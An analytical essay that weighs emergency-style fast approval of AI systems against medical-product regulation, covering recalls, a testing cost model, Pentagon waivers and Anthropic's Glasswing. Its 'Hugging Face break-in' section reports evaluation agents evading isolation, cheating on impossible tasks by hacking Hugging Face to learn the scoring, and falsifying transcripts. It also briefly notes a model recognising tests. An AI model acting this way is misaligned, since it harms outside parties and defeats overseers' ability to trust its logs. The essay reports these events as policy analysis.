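*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of the 950 AI-enabled devices had been recalled. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. Lee and colleagues suggest issuing clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirmatory data, much like the EU's conditional authorisation for medicines.

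A later study makes the link between weak evidence and recalls look less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled after a median of 458 days. Devices with no information about clinical studies had an estimated 39% higher hazard of recall, but the range of plausible values included no difference.

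Recalls are also a poor measure of how many devices are faulty, for the same reason that revocations were. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* gives lower rates of recalls and reported harm for AI devices than for other 510(k) devices, but the reports are too poor for this to be reassuring. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the 943 reports of harm or malfunction for AI devices in the FDA's database. More than 98% concerned fewer than five products. None gave the location of the event, and the database does not show how often each device was used.

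The reporting system also suits hardware better than AI. A nurse can report a cracked pump. But if a hospital buys new scanners and the model that reads the scans gradually starts to miss more tumours, nobody has anything obvious to report, because no single scan looks like a malfunction. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, the FDA's 2025 draft guidance advises manufacturers to have a plan for monitoring performance after release, so that they can find and respond to such changes.

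### Where AI differs from a medicine

The prediction models served a single medical purpose. General-purpose models differ from medical products in several ways that make emergency permission harder to get right.

An emergency use authorization covers a named use, but a hospital may buy a general model to draft discharge letters, and a week later its doctors may be asking it about drug doses. Evidence that the model writes good letters is very little evidence that it gets doses right. An agency can address this by authorizing the use instead of the model, but only if it can stop people from using the model for anything else.

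A fault in a model can also affect everyone at once. The Janssen vaccine caused clots in very few recipients, partly because people's bodies differ. Copies of a model are identical, so an input that makes one copy fail will tend to make all of them fail, and a bad update can reach every hospital at the same time. Performance can still vary widely between hospitals, as the sepsis model's did, because their patients and records differ.

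Developers cannot always withdraw an AI model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it, people can copy the model and keep using it whatever the developer or a regulator decides. Doctors could still prescribe hydroxychloroquine after the FDA revoked its emergency authorization, but a manufacturer can at least stop making a drug. Because publishing weights cannot be undone, there is reason to ask for more evidence before release.

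Deliberate misuse has no close equivalent in the COVID-19 record. The virus became resistant to bamlanivimab through evolution, whereas people who want to get round a model's safeguards search for weaknesses on purpose and share what works. A good result in a red-teaming exercise may therefore lose its value within weeks, even though the model has not changed.

The model has often changed as well by the time a trial reports. Morley, Morton and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI*, point out that randomized trials have traditionally tested a single intervention such as a drug, whereas an AI system may update itself after the review. OpenAI released three frontier models between April and September 2026. Even a trial as fast as RECOVERY, which took about three months to produce its first results, could easily report on a version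 that most users had already stopped using. A hospital can avoid this problem by keeping one version throughout the study, but it would miss improvements in newer versions.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's 2026 system card for Astra reports that the model often mentioned being evaluated.

### What is easier with AI

Other differences favour AI, especially when a company or hospital runs the model on servers it controls.

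An AI system can log every use. The federal government never learned how many patients took the hydroxychloroquine it sent out, but the health agency could know by the end of the first day how many patients its model had assessed and how it had rated each one's risk. The log would not include what happened to those patients afterward. If the model rates a woman as low risk and she dies at home, the agency will find out only by linking the log to hospital and death records, as RECOVERY did for its patients.

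It can also withdraw the model within hours. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* notes that taking a model off a public interface prevents outsiders from misusing it there, although someone may still steal the weights. The FDA could not withdraw the antibody tests of 2020 this quickly, because they were already in laboratories all over the country. But fast withdrawal only shortens the last part of the detection time. If a model misjudges older patients for six months before anyone notices, switching it off quickly does not undo the harm from those months.

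The most valuable advantage is probably that the agency can randomize the rollout. It probably cannot train staff at every hospital in the same week, so some hospitals will have to wait anyway. The agency can draw lots to decide which, then compare deaths at hospitals that have the model with deaths at those still waiting. This would provide the comparison that the Mayo Clinic's plasma program lacked, without denying the model to anyone who could have had it sooner.

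By the usual statistical standards, a trial that assigns patients individually needs about 3,200 in each group to detect a fall in deaths from 10% to 8%. With 500 admissions a day, the agency could enroll them in about two weeks, but it would then have to wait to see who survives. Assigning whole hospitals takes more patients, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar results. Assigning individuals has a different problem, because a doctor who learns from the model's warnings may start to treat patients in the comparison group differently too.

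### The Hugging Face break-in

Drug regulation concentrates on when a product reaches patients, but serious harm from AI can come before release. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release does little to address theft of a model, misuse by employees, or a model that pursues unintended goals during training or internal use. It compared developers to laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which must take strong precautions long before they have a product to sell.

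An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 bore this out. On July 8 the company began running tens of thousands of agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) on a test of hacking ability. One of the models was for internal use only. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored. By July 11 they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

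According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, and staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. They could have cut off the agents' access then, two weeks before the break-in, but nobody was required to act on the alert.

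OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. The agents under test were apparently less well guarded than the models the public uses. A rule about public release would not have covered them, however strict its evidence floor. More testing might not have helped either, because the agents did the damage during a test. Tests of dangerous abilities need a secure environment, and a developer in a hurry may neglect that as well as the tests themselves.

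The incident also shows the value and limits of good logs. OpenAI could give the investigators more than a thousand full transcripts, far better material than the FDA had on most COVID-19 products. But the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, which a drug cannot do to its own safety data.

### Should developers have to prove benefit?

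The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues that AI regulators should learn from drug regulation, including its requirement for proof that a product works. Most of the tests that developers run on frontier models are designed to detect dangers, and a harmless but useless model could pass all of those.

Proof of benefit matters even more in an emergency. The case for skipping tests is that people will suffer while they wait, but waiting harms them only if the model would have helped. Accuracy alone doesn't show this. The Deterioration Index could predict a crisis a day ahead, but patients gain from the warning only if doctors can use that day to help them. Morley and colleagues propose testing a health model first on its developer's own data, then on another group of patients, then in live use at several centres, and ideally in a randomized trial.

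Anyone who wants "an FDA for AI" should say whether they mean the FDA's standard for drugs or its standard for AI devices. The agency demands good trials for most new drugs, but it has cleared most AI devices without a reported study design. AI developers who had to meet only the device standard would often have to prove very little.

One objection is that a general model has thousands of uses, and no developer could run a trial for each. This seems a decisive argument against requiring proof of benefit before releasing any general model. It is much weaker against requiring proof for particular high-stakes uses, and it has hardly any force in an emergency, because whoever asks for an exception must already have a use in mind.

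Trials also take money and time. Large companies can afford them more easily than small ones, and a long trial would delay what people might learn from releasing a model early and gradually. A randomized rollout removes much of this objection for a hospital tool, because the trial takes place while people are using the tool.

A harder problem is that a model's benefits and harms may fall on different people. A patient who takes a risky drug usually bears most of the risk and can refuse it. Someone whose bank account is emptied with the help of an AI model never agreed to that risk, and a trial that follows only the model's users would miss the loss. Proof of benefit to users would therefore have to supplement the tests for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, not replace them.

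### Which AI systems the analogy fits

| AI system | Strength of the analogy | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model for one medical decision, run by a hospital or agency | Strong | It has one purpose, and staff can count patients, follow them up and switch it off |
| General model used for one supervised task | Fairly strong for that task | Versions change, and staff may start using it for other things |
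| General model offered to the public from the developer's servers | Weak for judging benefit, better for monitoring | It has too many uses to test, but the developer can log use and cut access |
| Model with published weights | Weak | Nobody can count the uses or withdraw the copies |
| Agents working inside a developer | Very weak | They can do harm before anyone decides on release |

The health agency can partly control where its model belongs in this table. It can keep one version for the whole emergency, run it on its own servers and let staff use it only to find patients who need extra attention. These steps take far less than three weeks, and they would let the agency rely much more on what regulators learned from medical products. If it instead lets every hospital download and adapt the model, it can learn much less about what to expect from the experience with vaccines and drugs.

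## How can the cost of waiting be weighed against the risk of testing less?

The health agency can keep control of its model and switch it off if something goes wrong, but it still has to decide whether to wait three weeks for the tests. Patients may die either way. A short calculation helps show which facts matter most, though it can't settle the decision.

### The basic comparison

Waiting does harm if the model is sound, because patients go without it while the tests run. Testing does good if the model is faulty and the tests reveal the fault, because the agency then never uses it. To compare the two, the agency needs to estimate seven quantities:

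- p: the probability that the model is faulty
- s: the probability that the tests catch a faulty model
- T: the number of days the tests take
- b: the benefit of a sound model per day
- h: the harm from a faulty model per day
- D: the detection time in days, from first use to withdrawal
- R: irreversible harm that the agency could not reduce by withdrawing the model quickly

Benefit and harm have to be in the same unit, such as the number of patients who end up better or worse off. For a hospital model, R might be the harm from a leak of patients' records. R could be very large for a model with published weights, because nobody can withdraw them.

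A faulty model does a total harm of h × D + R, and the probability that testing prevents this is p × s. Waiting loses a benefit of b × T if the model is sound, which has a probability of 1 − p. On average, then, testing first is better when:

p × s × (h × D + R) > (1 − p) × b × T

This assumes that sound models always pass the tests. It also assumes that a fault the tests miss does the same harm whether or not the agency tested, so such faults don't affect the comparison.

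### A worked example

In this invented example, the model has a 10% chance of being faulty, and 20 days of tests would catch 70% of faulty models. A sound model helps ten patients a day, a faulty one harms ten, and none of the harm is irreversible.

The loss from waiting is 0.9 × 10 × 20 = 180. If the agency would notice a fault after 30 days of use, testing prevents a loss of only 0.1 × 0.7 × 10 × 30 = 21, so the agency should start at once. The table shows how the answer changes with the detection time and the irreversible harm.

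| Detection time (D) | Irreversible harm (R) | Testing saves | Waiting costs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 | 21 | 180 | Use now |
| 230 days | 0 | 161 | 180 | Use now, narrowly |
| About 257 days | 0 | 180 | 180 | No difference |
| 30 days | 5,000 | 371 | 180 | Test first |

The 230 days are the median time to revocation for COVID-19 products, a rough stand-in for detection time. An agency that monitors its model well has less reason to delay, but monitoring does little to reduce irreversible harm. In the last row, testing first is better even though the agency would notice the fault within a month.

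Different assumptions can also change the answer. If the tests wrongly rejected 5% of sound models and the emergency had another 180 days to run, the loss from testing would rise by 81. Testing would be worth more if the developer could repair the faults it revealed, because patients would eventually get a working model.

### Testing for part of the time, or during use

The agency can also stop testing before the 20 days are up. It should keep testing as long as another day of tests is likely to prevent more harm than a day's delay causes. In symbols, another day is worthwhile if the increase in s, multiplied by p × (h × D + R), is greater than (1 − p) × b.

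Suppose the detection time is 230 days, and the tests catch 40% of faulty models in the first five days, 55% by day ten and 70% by day 20. The first five days save 92 and cost 45. The next five save about 35 and also cost 45, so the agency should stop after day five. Testing for the full 20 days would be slightly worse than not testing, but a short round of the most productive tests is clearly worthwhile. With the irreversible harm of 5,000 and a detection time of 30 days, the agency should test until day ten by the same calculation.

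The agency could also start using the model today, run the full 20 days of tests while using it, and withdraw it on day 20 if the tests found a fault. Assuming no irreversible harm, the expected harm from the faults that the tests catch would be 0.1 × 0.7 × 10 × 20 = 14, far less than the 180 lost by waiting. Testing first would be better only if a faulty model did about 13 times as much harm each day as a sound one does good.

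This works only if the agency really would withdraw a model that hospitals had used for three weeks. It also fails when the harm is irreversible. With R at 5,000, the loss from testing during use would be 364, about twice the loss from waiting.

### What a clean test result shows

The value of s depends partly on how often the fault shows up. If a model fails in 1% of uses, it has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent trials without failing. So if testers run 300 trials and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, this upper limit is about three divided by the number of trials. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

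A 1% limit may be good enough for the health agency. If its model assesses 500 patients a day, the limit allows up to five failures a day, and doctors may catch some of them. For a public chatbot with ten million uses a day, the same limit allows up to 100,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, but testers cannot tell from 300 trials. They would need about 30 million trials without a failure to bring the limit down to one failure a day.

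Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get round this problem. They estimated how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet produced one, and extrapolated from the riskiest questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such a forecast is more useful than no estimate, but a tenfold error could easily change the agency's decision.

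The number of failure-free trials needed before release depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) gives the example of a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one unnecessarily. The regulator begins with even odds between a harm rate of 1% and a rate of 0.5%. By Kaur's formula, 915 trials without a failure would justify release. If an emergency made delay ten times as bad, the regulator would still need 458. Urgency can therefore justify a good deal less testing, but here making delay ten times worse only halves the number of trials.

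These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers often write many versions of the same prompt, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well. By Kaur's approximation, 300 prompts in groups of 25 similar ones could provide only about as much information as 88 independent trials, which would raise the upper limit from 1% to about 3.4%.

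A skilled attempt to break a model can provide far more evidence than another batch of standard prompts. Kaur considers a red-teaming campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Kaur calculates that if the campaign fails, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts that test for a harm occurring once in 1,000 uses and don't find it. An agency with little time should therefore look for better tests before settling for fewer.

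The agency should also base the calculation on its best estimate of the failure rate, not on the 1% limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions. The agency should then check how much the answer changes if its estimate is wrong.

### Thresholds that vary with the disease

Drug researchers have made similar calculations with real data. Regulators commonly require a trial that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked whether this threshold should be the same for every disease.

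"Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?" calculates which clinical trial design would do patients the least expected harm, including how high a chance of approving an ineffective drug to accept. The usual threshold is 2.5%. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, the best threshold was 23.9% to 27.8%. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual threshold was too lenient.

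The difference comes from how much harm each of the two possible mistakes does. An earlier version of the study, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), used data on deaths and disability to rate the severity of diseases from 0 to 1. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The side effects of every drug were scored at 0.07. A useless drug with side effects therefore adds little to the burden of pancreatic cancer, but it may be worse than prostate cancer itself. The study also counted the harm patients suffer while they wait for a trial to finish, which corresponds to b × T in the agency's calculation.

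The best trial for a pancreatic cancer drug still had 1,027 patients in each group, compared with 1,345 in a standard trial with a 90% chance of recognising an effective drug. So the severity of the disease justified accepting a much weaker result and running a somewhat smaller trial, but not skipping the trial.

The exact thresholds depend on debatable assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that half of the drugs entering these trials work. If only one in ten worked, a 28% threshold would let through about 25 ineffective drugs for every ten effective ones, and the best threshold would be stricter.

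Chaudhuri, Lo and colleagues (2020) later extended the method to epidemics in *Bayesian Adaptive Clinical Trials for Anti-Infective Therapeutics during Epidemic Outbreaks*. They calculated a threshold of 7.1% for a COVID-19 drug if each infected person infects two others. If each infects four, the threshold rises to 17.3% and the number of patients in each group falls from 242 to 158, because a faster-spreading disease leaves less time to learn before most of the damage is done.

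Chaudhuri and colleagues' best threshold for a vaccine was 13.6%, looser than for a drug, whereas the FDA demanded more evidence for vaccines in 2020. Their threshold was looser partly because they assumed, based on past development programmes, that vaccines had a 40% chance of success and other products 23%. They also counted the harm of a useless product as the false sense of security it gives people, and left out side effects. They recognised that wrongly approving a dangerous vaccine would do much more harm, and recommended faster approval for products "known to be safe". The health agency can't assume that an untested model is safe, just as the FDA couldn't assume it of a new vaccine meant for millions of healthy people.

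### The value of keeping options open

Irreversibility is a further reason to wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed this for the development of natural areas. If officials leave a valley alone this year, they can still build a dam there next year, but if they build it now, they can't get the valley back. When officials expect to learn more, they should count what economists call quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

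*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) gives a formula for a choice over two periods. Suppose a developer is considering publishing a model's weights. There is a 90% chance that this will do good worth 100 in the long run, and a 10% chance that it will do harm worth 500. The expected benefit is 40, so publishing seems worthwhile.

Now suppose another three months of tests would show which case is true. The developer could then publish only in the good case, for an average benefit of 90. That is 50 more than publishing now, so waiting is better unless having the weights three months earlier is worth more than 50. Fisher and Hanemann stress that an irreversible action can still be right, as it would be here if having the weights early were worth 60.

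The argument changes if people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of offshore oil, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. They thought environmental harm was different, since scientists can usually study it without drilling.

The health agency has both kinds of question. It can use old records to find out whether the model misjudges older patients, without putting anyone at risk. But to find out whether doctors respond usefully to the model's warnings, it has to let some doctors use it. That is a good reason to run a trial in a few hospitals rather than send the model to every hospital at once, because the agency will probably learn most of what it needs to know from the first few.

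Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, reaches a similar conclusion about when companies should adopt AI. By his calculation, a limited pilot is better than waiting if the expected value of what the company learns to do exceeds the pilot's cost. Tewari, a venture investor, is concerned with the company's returns, so harm to outsiders would have to be added to that cost.

### What the calculation leaves out

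The agency's formula treats ten patients helped and ten patients harmed as cancelling out. Many people would object if the ten harmed were always over 80 and the ten helped were always younger. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that it is hard to weigh small benefits for many people against terrible consequences for an "unfortunate few".

The agency can give more weight to some harms, but then the answer depends on a moral judgment. If it gives harm to older patients three times as much weight as other harm, the weighted benefit of testing in the example with a 230-day detection time rises from 161 to 483, and the agency should test first. With a 30-day detection time, it should still use the model at once.

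Consent is also missing. A patient with pancreatic cancer can decide that a doubtful drug is worth the risk, which is partly why a looser threshold seems fair. A patient whom the agency's model rates as low risk may not know that the hospital used a model. The agency could tell patients and let them refuse, but many people in an emergency department are in no condition to decide.

A failure can also make people trust the next product less. If doctors learn that a model missed dozens of dying patients, they may ignore a better one the following winter. The agency could include this effect in R, but it would have to guess the size. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) quotes a 1994 objection that the consequences of stopping a trial or recommending a treatment are so uncertain that putting values on them is "rather speculative". The objection is reasonable, but an agency that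 refuses to do the calculation still has to decide, and nobody will be able to see what weight it gave each harm.

The least certain number is often p, since the agency wants to run the tests because it doesn't know whether the model is faulty. Instead of estimating p, it can work out how high p would have to be for testing first to be better. In the example, this threshold is about 49% with no irreversible harm and a detection time of 30 days. It falls to 11% if detection takes 230 days, and to 5% if detection takes 30 days but the irreversible harm of 5,000 is included.

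The agency may not know whether p is 10% or 30%. It doesn't need to know in the 30-day case, but the uncertainty matters a great deal in the 230-day case, where the agency should be wary of optimistic guesses. Most of the COVID-19 prediction models that Wynants and colleagues reviewed had a high risk of bias. This doesn't mean most were harmful, but it suggests that 10% would be an optimistic estimate for a model built in a hurry.

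### Should standards fall in a crisis?

In the spring of 2020, the ethicists London and Kimmelman argued in *Against pandemic research exceptionalism* that researchers were using the pandemic as an excuse for bad studies. They thought this excuse rested on three mistaken assumptions.

London and Kimmelman argue against the view that weak evidence now is better than strong evidence later, because an emergency does not remove the problems that careful methods exist to solve. Small early studies often make a drug look promising when later trials find no benefit, and few drugs work well enough for a small study with no proper comparison to show it. Weak studies can also make it harder to recruit patients for strong ones.

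London and Kimmelman also reject the assumption that randomized trials conflict with a doctor's duty to give each patient the best care. They argue that if experts don't know which treatment is better, no patient in the trial gets care that is known to be worse.

The third assumption is that researchers should be free to study what they like, how they like. London and Kimmelman think that researchers owe the public useful information and should therefore coordinate. *Back to WHAT?*, a later paper on research ethics in pandemics, quotes their main example. More than 18 North American trials of hydroxychloroquine planned to enrol over 75,000 patients in total, which left fewer patients for trials of anything else. Simmons (2020) reports in *COVID-19 Treatments* that London and Kimmelman wanted sponsors to test several treatments side by side under one protocol, as RECOVERY did.

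London and Kimmelman also advised regulators not to grant emergency authorization to unproven treatments. The emergency authorizations of hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma that year support their concern.

The usual reply is that people also die because of delay. The economist Alex Tabarrok made this case five years earlier in *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article for FEE, a free-market educational foundation. If the FDA approves a bad drug, newspapers can name the people who died. If it is slow to approve a good one, the dead are in an "invisible graveyard", because nobody knows which of them the drug would have saved. Officials therefore have a strong incentive to be too cautious. Tabarrok cited Montazerhodjat and Lo's work in support.

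Tabarrok is probably right about the incentive, and the shortage of COVID-19 tests in February 2020 shows how much harm caution can do. But Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated how strong a result regulators should demand from a randomized trial, so their results don't support weaker designs, such as studies without a comparison group. Wanting a looser threshold for deadly diseases, as Tabarrok does, is consistent with insisting on well-designed trials, as London and Kimmelman do.

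Much of the remaining disagreement depends on how likely the product is to work. The agency's example began with a model that was 90% likely to be sound, which already implies a fair amount of evidence. Chaudhuri and colleagues gave a new anti-infective drug only a 23% chance of success. If the agency's model were that doubtful and everything else stayed the same, waiting would lose 46 lives and testing would save 162, even with a detection time of only 30 days. London and Kimmelman were writing about products like this, where a delay is much less likely to lead to deaths.

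Some changes save time without weakening the evidence. *Adapting research ethics for global health crises*, a review of the guidelines that appeared during COVID-19, found that they allowed more flexible ways of meeting ethical standards and were not meant to lower them. For example, ethics committees met online, and researchers obtained consent without meeting patients in person. In the agency's formula, changes like these reduce T and leave s unchanged.

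## Who claims urgency for AI, and do the claims hold?

In 2025 and 2026, people who wanted AI in use sooner mostly pointed to foreign militaries, cyberattacks or commercial rivals. Five questions help to judge such a claim:

- Is the threat specific and near?
- Would this system reduce it?
- Is there an alternative?
- Does the urgency end?
- Does whoever makes the claim gain from it?

The health agency's claim holds up fairly well. The infection is already filling hospitals, the wave will pass, and the agency earns nothing from the model. But whether the model would help is less clear, and doctors can use their own judgment without it. The results are more mixed for the three claims made for AI.

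| | Military competition | Cyber defence | Commercial competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and near? | Only in part | Yes | Yes, but the threat is a rival's product |
| Would the system reduce the threat? | Not yet shown | Yes, if people install the fixes | No |
| Alternative? | The model already in use | Other models and basic security | Keep the safeguards |
| Does it end? | No | In part | In principle |
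| Does the claimant gain? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Military competition

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, sent Pentagon leaders a new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He directed the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive the department's own rules, but not requirements set by Congress. The barriers he listed include testing, certification and the security approvals that software needs before it runs on a military network.

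Hegseth argues that AI will change warfare over the next decade and that commercial models are improving so quickly that a military using last year's model wastes much of its advantage. He also thinks people learn what a model is good for by using it. He wants small teams to give operators models, collect feedback within days and send out improvements faster than an enemy can adapt. He concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how far a model does what people intend. In a speech that Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called barriers such as testing and contracting rules "operational risks".

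Safety can be a reason to approve a new model quickly, because people go on using the old one while they wait, and the old one may be less safe. In Gray Swan's tests, for example, Astra resisted hostile instructions much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A military that used Sol and took a year to approve Astra would have spent that year with the more vulnerable model.

Thirty days includes about 21 working days, which is close to the European Commission's benchmark and more than most outside testers of frontier models have had. A department with a good test team ready could learn a lot in that time, though it would also have to install and secure the model.

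Kane and Chaudhry (2026) criticize the strategy in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, but they accept the argument that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal. They also describe how much the military already relies on AI. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

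That figure measures how fast the system was, but it is not evidence that the targets were correct or that a model released a month earlier would have done better. The Pentagon already has working models, so the benefit of skipping tests on a new one is only the improvement over the old one. Suppose the old model summarises 90 intelligence reports out of 100 correctly and the new one 93. Waiting three weeks then means three more bad summaries per 100 during those weeks. That may matter a lot in a war, but it is a much smaller loss than having no model, and a hidden fault in the new model could easily outweigh it.

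The public memorandum is also vague about the threat. Hegseth mentioned adversaries but named no country, enemy system or date by which the United States would fall behind, though the classified annex may be more specific. He planned seven projects to show whether the new approach worked, with first demonstrations due within six months. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department missed that deadline and by mid-August had not commented on the projects' progress.

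The memorandum applies the same 30-day target to very different uses. One of the seven projects gives AI models to three million civilian and military staff, and another develops agents for work that includes "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. A strike on the wrong building is much harder to correct than a faulty summary of a travel policy.

### Who checks the Pentagon's waivers?

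The Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering runs the Barrier Removal Board. Since August 2025 the same official has also overseen the AI office that must get new models into use, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. So the person responsible for speed also runs the board that can waive the tests. During COVID-19, by contrast, one agency, BARDA, applied for the hydroxychloroquine authorization, and another, the FDA, could have refused it.

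The law article *Governance as a “Blocker”*, from George Washington University, criticises the memorandum for treating oversight and speed as a zero-sum trade. It argues that testing, once the baseline, is now something officials can negotiate away. It warns that the department is giving officials more power to waive rules while losing the experienced staff who would know when a waiver is safe. Jessica Tillipman, a law professor at the same university, pointed out that the memorandum mentions no compensating controls for the waivers, as Kirkland (2026) reports in *Professor*. A compensating control might be a second check by a human analyst while a test is outstanding.

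Two reports from GAO, Congress's audit office, support the warning about staff. The first, *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 30, 2026), covers the office that oversees operational tests of new weapons. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its workforce. According to GAO, its authorized civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within a month and had recovered only to 45 by January 2026. The number of programs it oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, though staff cuts were only one of several reasons.

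Staff told GAO that they had been given more programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that weapons with undocumented faults were now more likely to reach troops. The office gives little attention to the programs the Pentagon wants to move fastest. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track route for new weapons. Some staff also worried that the military services could choose that route to avoid certain tests.

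GAO's October report deals with AI directly. By February 2026, the department's Responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorized positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news summary of the report, adds that the council coordinating this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026. The department agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage.

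GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten cases cannot represent the 378 AI uses the department had counted by February 2026. But the three respondents' uncertainty is worrying because the Pentagon's strategy depends on learning from use, which is hard to do quickly if nobody monitors the outputs.

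Neither report shows that the January memorandum caused these problems. The cuts to the weapons testing office came seven months before it, and the council stopped meeting in late 2024. GAO also did not find that an untested AI model had harmed anyone. But the reports do show that the Pentagon gave itself more freedom to waive tests at a time when it had fewer people to run them or to notice a fault afterwards.

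The conflict between testing and speed may also be smaller than Hegseth suggests. GAO notes that the Pentagon, in its 2022 plan, presented responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, because people use a system more readily when they have reason to trust it. Kane and Chaudhry similarly argue that soldiers will work around a model if nobody can tell them when it fails. If they are right, some of the time saved by testing less will be lost in the field.

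President Trump extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies on June 5. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and dropped that policy's several layers of review before deployment, as the Small Wars Journal (2026) observed. It still requires testing and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods. Speed and testing are compatible if the methods and testers are ready when a new model arrives, but GAO's findings put that in doubt.

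### Cyber defence

Anthropic's claim of urgency in April 2026 was much more specific. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps less careful ones, to have similar models soon, so it gave the model only to selected defenders.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three of the flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In the third case, the model combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. The software's maintainers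 had fixed all three before Anthropic described them.

Anthropic first gave the model to eleven partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It had tested the model and published a system card, but it lacked safeguards good enough to block the most dangerous requests from the public. In effect, Anthropic relaxed the safeguard requirement for organizations it had reason to trust, much as the FDA can restrict an emergency drug to certain hospitals.

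Defenders need a head start because fixing a flaw takes longer than exploiting it. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it, but a defender has to confirm it, write and test a patch, and wait for millions of users to install it. Anthropic explains that researchers conventionally publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. If attackers got an equally good model on the same day as defenders, they could exploit flaws while defenders were still fixing them. A head start of about three months would let defenders complete one round of repairs.

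Techzine reported that within a month Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. The bottleneck was the number of people available to check the findings and write patches.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic refused to release details that would let outsiders check its account. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and called the project "a fantastic PR move".

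His complaint about patches is the most important, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. A month was probably too soon to expect many fixes, since 90 days is the usual time allowed for one. But if maintainers can handle only a few hundred serious flaws a month, finding another 10,000 adds little to safety, and money for maintainers may do more good than wider access to the model. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups, compared with up to $100 million in credits for using its own model.

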